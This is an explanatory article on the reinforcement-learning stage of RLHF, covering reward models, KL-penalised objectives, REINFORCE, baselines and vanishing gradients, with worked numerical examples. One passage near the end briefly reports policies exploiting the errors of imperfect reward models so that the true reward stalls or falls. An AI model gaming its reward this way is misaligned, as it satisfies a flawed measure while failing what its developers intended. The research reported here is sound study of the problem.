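# Policy gradients and actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback

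## The reinforcement learning stage of training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. The usual algorithm is a policy-gradient method, which samples answers from the language model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some policy-gradient methods, called actor-critic methods, treat the language model as the actor and also train a critic, another model that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer.

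Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to continuing a text in a given style and to summarising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) improved the summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests with InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. Developers now treat RLHF as one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it between imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards, which are automatic checks such as whether a final answer is correct.

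### Sampling an answer token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". The vocabulary contains about 32,000 tokens in Meta's early Llama models and 128,000 in Llama 3.

Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

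$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already drawn. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Implementations use logarithms, which turn the product into the sum −0.693 − 0.916 − 0.105 ≈ −1.715.

Because each draw is random, one prompt can yield many different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Dividing the model's raw token scores by a temperature below 1 before converting them to probabilities concentrates the draws on likely tokens; Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for their style tasks. Reinforcement learning needs some variety because, if the model always produced the same answer, the algorithm would have no better answer to move towards.

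In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is such a rule, so "policy" here means the language model being trained.

### From imitation to comparison

Training begins with pretraining, which fits the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Ouyang and colleagues turned such a model into an assistant in three stages, and the order of those stages became standard.

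Training from human feedback starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually excludes the prompt's tokens.

Stiennon and colleagues point out, however, that the imitation loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards copying weak demonstrations as well as strong ones. Demonstrations can also be hard to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

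In the next stage, researchers collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings, and instead asked them to pick the best of four answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons.

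The reward model is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and a complete answer. Pairwise labels contain no such numbers, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

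$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Zeng and colleagues reach the same formula from a picture of how people choose. Each answer has an underlying value, the judge perceives that value with some random error, and the judge picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that labelers actually made:

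$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Take an invented case. The prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and the policy has sampled four answers.

| Answer | Content | Reward-model score | Predicted chance that a labeler prefers A to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and clear | 2.0 | – |
| B | Correct but clumsy | 1.0 | 73% |
| C | Vague | 0.5 | 82% |
| D | Wrong | −0.5 | 92% |

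Suppose a labeler prefers A to B, and A's score is 1.0 higher. The predicted probability of that choice is σ(1.0) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeler had preferred B, the predicted probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. A training step therefore widens the gap with a weight of 0.269 if the labeler prefers A, and narrows it with a weight of 0.731 if the labeler prefers B.

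The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would have produced the same loss, so comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Under that convention, D's −0.5 would mean only that D scored below the average demonstration.

The reward model's scores are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose comparisons were not used in training. The models predicted 69.6% of these labelers' choices, against 72.4% for the labelers in the training data. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects real disagreement between people. A single score per answer cannot represent that disagreement, because it averages over everyone who supplied comparisons and may match no individual's preferences.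 Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) stress this weakness in *RLHF Deciphered*.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model and trains on prompts without human answers or labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 such prompts. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of answers from the supervised models.

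### States, actions and rewards in text

Reinforcement learning developed around problems such as balancing a pole or playing a video game, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Chaudhari and colleagues apply these terms to text generation, where each step produces one token.

| Term | Meaning for a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus the tokens drawn so far |
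| Action | The next token |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token, given the state |
| Transition | Appending the chosen token to the text |
| Reward | Usually zero until the answer is complete, then the reward model's score |
| Episode | One prompt and one complete answer |

The prompt "Name the capital of France" is an initial state. If the policy draws "Paris", the next state is the prompt followed by "Paris". If it then draws the end-of-sequence token, the episode ends and the reward model scores the answer.

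The transition is deterministic because adding the same token to the same text always gives the same new text. In robotics, the same push on a real object can have different results. After the prompt, the only randomness in text generation comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The number of possible actions is far larger than in most games, since every token in the vocabulary is available at every step.

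Stiennon and colleagues rewarded only whole summaries, so a summary of 40 tokens involved 40 actions but received one score. That score does not show which tokens contributed to it. Chaudhari and colleagues note that such delayed feedback makes optimisation harder and increases the number of samples needed. One response is to use a critic, which estimates the expected return at every token.

Standard reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. RLHF usually sets the factor to 1, so the final score counts in full for every token, including the first.

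Many authors use a coarser description, in which the whole answer is a single action. The state is the prompt, and the episode ends after the policy produces one answer and receives one reward. This one-step decision problem is called a contextual bandit, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment in those terms. Both descriptions fit the same data, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They lead to different algorithms when someone wants to credit tokens separately.

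### The objective

The aim is a high average score on the policy's own answers, less a charge for moving away from the starting point. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. With prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$, the quantity to maximise is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

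KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. Since the reward and the penalty are both averaged over answers from the current policy, an implementation can subtract the penalty from the reward and give each answer $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. all wrote the reward this way. The training objective for the main InstructGPT models had an extra term that raised the probability of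 ordinary pretraining text.

The four answers about the sky illustrate the formula. If they were the only possible answers and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.25, a policy identical to the reference would have an expected reward of (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.75 and no penalty. If training then changed the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected reward would rise to 1.15 and the divergence to 0.106. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.011, so the objective would rise from 0.75 to about 1.14.

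No one can compute this sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{216}$ sequences of 48 tokens, almost none of which will ever appear. So the algorithm has to estimate the objective, and the direction that improves it, from the few answers it samples.

### The models in memory and one pass of the loop

The reinforcement learning stage uses up to four models. According to Lambert, the simplest version needs only a policy and a reward model, adding a KL penalty requires a reference model, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a critic.

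| Model | Starting point | Does this stage update it? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised model | Yes | Answers, and a probability for each token |
| Reference model | Supervised model | No | Its own probability for each of those tokens |
| Reward model | Language model trained on comparisons | No | One score per complete answer |
| Critic (PPO only) | Often the reward model | Yes | A prediction of the final reward at each token |

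The policy, reward model, critic and reference copy need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used one size for all four, so their largest runs involved four models of 6.7 billion parameters each. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. When an automatic check supplies the reward, no reward model is needed.

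One pass of the loop runs as follows.

1. The training program takes a batch of prompts, and the policy samples one or more answers to each. For the prompt about the sky it produces A, B, C and D. The program stores the log-probability of every token drawn.
2. The reward model processes each complete answer together with its prompt and outputs the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5.
3. The reference model processes the same answers without generating anything new. Its log-probabilities, compared with the stored ones, give the KL penalty.
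4. In PPO, the critic outputs a prediction at each token of the reward that the finished answer will receive.
5. The program works out an advantage for each answer or token, meaning how much better it did than expected, and uses the advantages to update the policy. PPO updates the critic as well.

The next pass begins with new answers from the updated policy, so the training data change as the model does. This makes the stage slower than supervised fine-tuning, where the answers exist before training starts. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled answers in each run. For summarisation, they used batches of 512 answers, or roughly 3,900 passes. They trained on each batch four times before discarding it and sampling new answers.

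## Computing a gradient from sampled text

Updating the policy requires the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the average score fastest. In supervised fine-tuning, backpropagation can compute the gradient with the chain rule because the loss varies smoothly with the token probabilities, which vary smoothly with the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the score depends on tokens drawn at random from those probabilities, and the chain rule can't carry derivatives through the random draw.

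### Why backpropagation stops at a sampled token

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.600 as the next token, and a small change to the parameters raises it to 0.601. With the same random number, the software almost always draws the same token, and the reward doesn't change. Occasionally it draws a different token, and the reward jumps. The slope of the reward with respect to the parameters is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient. The reward model is a differentiable neural network, but backpropagation through it stops at its input tokens.

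Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a derivative can pass through a random draw. A draw from a normal distribution can be written as $y = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard random noise. The output then changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so backpropagation works. An output that can only be 0 or 1 has no such form. If it is 1 with probability $p$ and the reward is $y^2$, the average reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Averaging the reward's derivative with respect to $y$, which is $2y$, gives $2p$, and this is correct only when $p = 0.5$. Tokens are harder still, because their numbers in the vocabulary are arbitrary labels, so a derivative with respect to them is meaningless.

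### The log-derivative identity

The way around the problem is to differentiate the probability of an answer and leave the answer itself alone. Take one prompt $x$ and ignore the KL penalty for the moment. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers, and only the probabilities in it depend on the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

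This expression is correct, but the sum has far too many terms to compute. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum is also not an average over the policy's own answers, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. Each term lacks the factor $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that sampling would supply.

A rule of calculus provides the factor. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log f = \nabla f / f$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives:

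$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program can now sample $N$ answers, compute the quantity in brackets for each, and take the mean. The logarithm also compensates for unequal sampling, because $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$, so an answer that the policy rarely produces counts for proportionally more when it does appear.

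Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning already computes every term on the right when it raises the probability of a token in a human-written answer. A policy-gradient step is therefore much like fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its score. A negative weight lowers the answer's probability.

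In robotics or games, the probability of an episode has further factors. If $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the probability of each next state, then:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Neither $\rho_0$ nor $P$ depends on $\theta$, so both drop out of the gradient. A robot can therefore learn by this method without a formula for the physics of its surroundings. For a language model, the transition terms are already zero, because the chosen token is appended with probability 1 and $\log 1 = 0$.

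Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy reaches state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards. Changing the policy changes which states it reaches, yet the formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$. In text, making a different first word more likely changes which partial answers follow, but estimating the gradient does not require calculating that change. It requires only samples of partial answers from the current policy. $Q^{\pi}$ is unknown, and replacing it with the observed return gives REINFORCE, which Williams had already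 published.

### What REINFORCE needs

Williams gave the update for a parameter $w$ as

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial w}$$

where α is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. The name is an acronym for the parts of this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that the average update equals α times the true gradient when every parameter has the same fixed α. He also covered episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, as in RLHF. In that case the update multiplies $r - b$ by the sum of the log-probability gradients from all the steps.

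The method requires sampled answers, the log-probabilities of their tokens and one score per answer. It does not differentiate the reward, so the score can come from a neural network, a person, a program that runs unit tests or a comparison with a known final answer. The update has the same form in every case.

Lambert's short program adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt, and multiplies each sum by the answer's advantage. It then averages over the batch and flips the sign, because optimisers minimise. Automatic differentiation produces the gradient, and the program must treat the advantages as constants during this step. The resulting "loss" serves only to give the right gradient at the current parameters. Unlike the loss in supervised fine-tuning, it is a poor guide to whether the model is improving, so the average reward is the better measure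 to track.

### A three-token example

As an example, suppose a policy produces one-token answers from a vocabulary of three. The tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. The policy's parameters are the three raw token scores, called logits. When the policy draws token $a$, the derivative of the log-probability of $a$ with respect to logit $k$ is $1 - p_k$ if $k = a$ and $-p_k$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$.

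| Token drawn | Probability | Reward | Gradient of its log-probability | Reward times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−1.0, −0.6, 1.6) |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives the exact gradient, (0.05, −0.27, 0.22). The formula $p_k(r_k - 0.9)$ for the gradient with respect to logit $k$ gives the same result. Token 3 has the highest reward, but token 2's logit changes most because its reward is well below average and it is fairly common. Adding the gradient to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.524, 0.228 and 0.248 and raises the expected reward from 0.90 to 1.02.

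A single sample is much less reliable than the average. Half of all draws produce token 1, and the resulting estimate lowers the logit of token 3, the best token. When the policy draws token 2, the worst one, the estimate is zero, so the update does not make that token less likely.

### Why a baseline reduces noise without changing the average

Subtracting a baseline corrects much of this. The proof that it leaves the average gradient unchanged takes one line, since the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1:

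$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step moves $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, but setting it equal to the answer's own reward would make every update zero.

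With a baseline of 0.9 in the three-token case, the weights become 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1. Token 1 is drawn often, and its reward is barely above average. Drawing it now gives (0.05, −0.03, −0.02), which hardly changes the policy. Drawing token 2 gives (0.45, −0.63, 0.18), which lowers the probability of the token with the lowest reward. The probability-weighted average of the three estimates is still (0.05, −0.27, 0.22).

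Total variance, the sum of the variances of the three components, measures the noise. It equals the average squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of the true gradient. Without a baseline it is 0.974 − 0.124 = 0.850, and with a baseline of 0.9 it is 0.429 − 0.124 = 0.305. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so the estimate without a baseline needs about 2.8 times as many samples to be equally precise. A baseline of about 0.94 minimizes the variance, but the minimum is 0.304, a negligible improvement over using the expected reward.

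A baseline matters more in RLHF than these numbers indicate, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change which token is better or what the true gradient is, but without a baseline it raises the total variance from 0.850 to about 74.5. If the baseline is the expected reward, it also rises by 10, and the variance stays at 0.305.

Williams's theorem holds for any baseline that is independent of the output, so it gives no basis for choosing one. He based his recommendation on experiments in which a running average of past rewards greatly sped up learning. In some of them, the baseline also changed what the algorithm learned. For example, Williams trained a unit to search for the maximum of a function by sampling from a normal distribution. Without a baseline, non-negative rewards could shrink the distribution's standard deviation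 to zero before its mean had reached any local maximum. In RLHF, the baseline usually comes from the rewards of other answers to the same prompt or from a learned critic.

With the KL penalty included, the reward contains $-\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which depends on θ, whereas the derivation assumed a reward that did not. Differentiating this term adds $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ to the gradient, but this expectation is zero by the identity used in the proof. A program can therefore compute the penalty, treat it as a fixed part of the reward and still obtain the right gradient on average.

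### Each token as an action, or the whole answer as one

The derivation works for both descriptions of text generation. When the whole answer counts as one action, the gradient estimate for one answer is

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and when each token counts as an action, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b_t\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

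where $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onwards. If the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, $G_t$ equals $r(x,y)$ at every token. If the baseline is also the same at every token, the two estimates are identical for every sampled answer.

Some common choices, such as applying the KL penalty token by token, break this equality but preserve the expected gradient. With per-token penalties, $G_t$ leaves out the penalties on tokens before $t$, whereas the whole-answer estimate includes the whole answer's penalty at every token. Shen and colleagues prove that removing earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient. Those rewards are already fixed when the policy samples token $t$, so they act as a baseline and contribute zero on average.

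Letting the baseline depend on the text so far also preserves the average gradient, and it can remove noise that a single baseline per prompt cannot. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each chosen with equal probability from two options, and the reward is 1 or 0 depending only on the first token. With a baseline of 0.5, every answer has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, and this advantage weights the second token's update even though that token didn't affect the reward. These updates cancel over many samples, but they add a variance of 0.125 to the gradient estimate. A baseline that depends on the first token can match the reward exactly, which makes the second token's advantage zero and removes this noise. Williams reported that REINFORCE, without such a baseline, was especially slow on multi-step episodes because it spread credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

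Other choices change the estimate's average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 200-token answer would receive only about 14% of the final reward, and the algorithm would no longer be maximising the expected score. Dividing each answer's sum by its length also changes the average, because it gives more weight to tokens in short answers. An inaccurate critic can also bias the estimate if its predictions replace part of the observed reward. The two views differ further when the program reuses answers from an older policy, since it must then correct for the change in probability either at each token or over the whole answer.

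### Prompts whose answers all score alike

More samples and better baselines reduce the noise around the true gradient, but they don't help when the true gradient is close to zero. In the three-token example, the gradient for each logit was the token's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. If every token the policy is likely to draw has nearly the same reward, all of these products are small, however bad that reward is.

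A policy can reach this state by becoming almost certain of a single action. Williams described a two-action learner whose average movement is always towards the better action, but which can still settle permanently on the worse one after a run of unlucky draws. Language models rarely become that certain about an entire answer, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that similar scores among the probable answers are enough to produce the same state.

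If the three probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the policy almost always samples one of the two tokens that earn nothing. Its expected reward is 0.001, and the gradient is about (−0.0005, −0.0005, 0.0010). If a person instead supplied token 3 as the correct answer, the supervised fine-tuning gradient would be (−0.5, −0.499, 0.999), which is a thousand times larger. When only one answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the policy gradient equals the supervised fine-tuning gradient for that answer multiplied by the answer's current probability.

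For rewards between −1 and 1, the general bound that Razin and colleagues proved is:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\Big(\mathrm{SD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{2/3}$$

$L$ is the length of the answer, SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers to the prompt, and γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits. Reducing the standard deviation a thousandfold lowers the bound on the gradient's norm a hundredfold. The bound can be loose. In the example above, it is 0.6, while the gradient's norm is about 0.001. A large standard deviation does not guarantee a large gradient. A similar bound applies to PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each round of updates.

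Adam, the usual optimiser, does not compensate for this effect, because the theorem applies to individual prompts and Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If a batch contains some prompts with varied rewards and others with uniform rewards, rescaling enlarges both contributions together, so the prompts with uniform rewards still have almost no influence.

The 2023 study measured how common the problem was on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of answering a question about it or describing a table, and those continuations all scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial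 standard deviation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

That correlation may also have arisen because PPO never sampled a good answer and so estimated the gradient badly. Razin and colleagues tested this with classification tasks, which have so few possible outputs that a program can compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned. On those examples, supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward, but reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, so poor sampling cannot be the whole explanation.

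Adjusting the usual settings did not solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for more varied output all lowered it. A supervised stage before PPO raised the average reward to 0.537. A shorter stage, with 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the examples, still led to 96% of the reward reached after a full one. Besides providing a better starting model, supervised fine-tuning is worth doing first because it makes some good answers probable enough for the policy to sample, so the rewards differ between samples. The experiments used small models and no reward functions learned from human feedback, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in RLHF.

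Developers usually judge a reward model trained on preferences by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps by reward variance, the square of the standard deviation in the earlier bound. When reward variance is low, even a noiseless update would be small. Baselines reduce a different quantity, gradient variance, which makes updates noisy.

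The 2025 paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that when the variance is small, the objective's higher derivatives are small as well as its gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every answer, the paper also shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it gives a high score to one good answer.

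In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of answer pairs that came from the policy itself. They made another by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale because multiplying every reward by a constant would otherwise inflate the variance.

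| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so their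 exact values mean little. With longer training, the imperfect models lost their advantage, and the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

High reward variance did not guarantee success in a second experiment, which used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between policies. Ranking reward models on a fixed set of answers can fail to show this, because reward variance depends on which answers a policy is likely to give. Developers can measure the variance before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from their own policy and comparing the scores. A small spread is harmless if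 the scores are already high, but if they are low, the prompt will contribute little to training until the policy begins to produce better answers.

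## Choosing policy gradients over the alternatives

A policy gradient is one of several ways to raise the scores of a language model's answers. Other methods learn a value for every possible next token, fine-tune the model on the best of several sampled answers, or train it directly on labelled comparisons without sampling. Researchers first chose policy gradients for text when models were much weaker, and some of their reasons no longer apply.

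### Text generation before human feedback

By 2015, neural networks could translate sentences, summarise news and caption images, and researchers trained them mostly to imitate human-written text. During training, the network predicted each word after a correct, human-written beginning, but in use it had to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Imitation also optimised a different measure from the one researchers cared about. For translation, that was usually BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. BLEU is calculated on finished sentences and has no usable derivative. REINFORCE suited this problem because it can optimise a score without differentiating it.

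Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied REINFORCE to all three tasks. A randomly initialised network choosing among thousands of words almost never produces a sentence with a useful score, so they first trained the network by imitation. They then used REINFORCE for only the last few words of each sentence and continued imitation for the rest, starting REINFORCE earlier in the sentence as training went on. A small regression model supplied the baseline.

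*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) replaced that baseline with a full critic. For each possible next word, the critic estimated how much the rest of the sentence would add to the score. Its predictions were much easier to make because its input included the human reference translation, which the actor did not have. A critic in RLHF usually has no reference answer, since most prompts come without a correct one.

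Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that these methods worked for the reasons people gave. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, they concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to improve a translation model only where the model was already close to the correct translation. In other cases, the right word had so little probability that the policy would take impractically long to find it. When they replaced the real reward with a constant, translation quality improved by a similar amount. A constant reward has an average gradient of zero, by the same identity that justifies baselines. But without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled, and it samples likely words most often. Choshen and colleagues suggested that part of the reported gains came from this sharpening of the distribution rather than from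 the reward.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour. They used advantage actor-critic for Atari games and trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO, for simulated robots. They preferred policy gradients because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived. A value-based learner stores estimates of future reward, which become outdated whenever the reward changes. A policy-gradient update uses scores from the current reward model, although any critic still has to adjust to the new reward.

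That argument is weaker for language models, because the reward model usually stays frozen during the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's later work on text still used policy gradient methods, but the main reason for using them was now the strength of the starting model.

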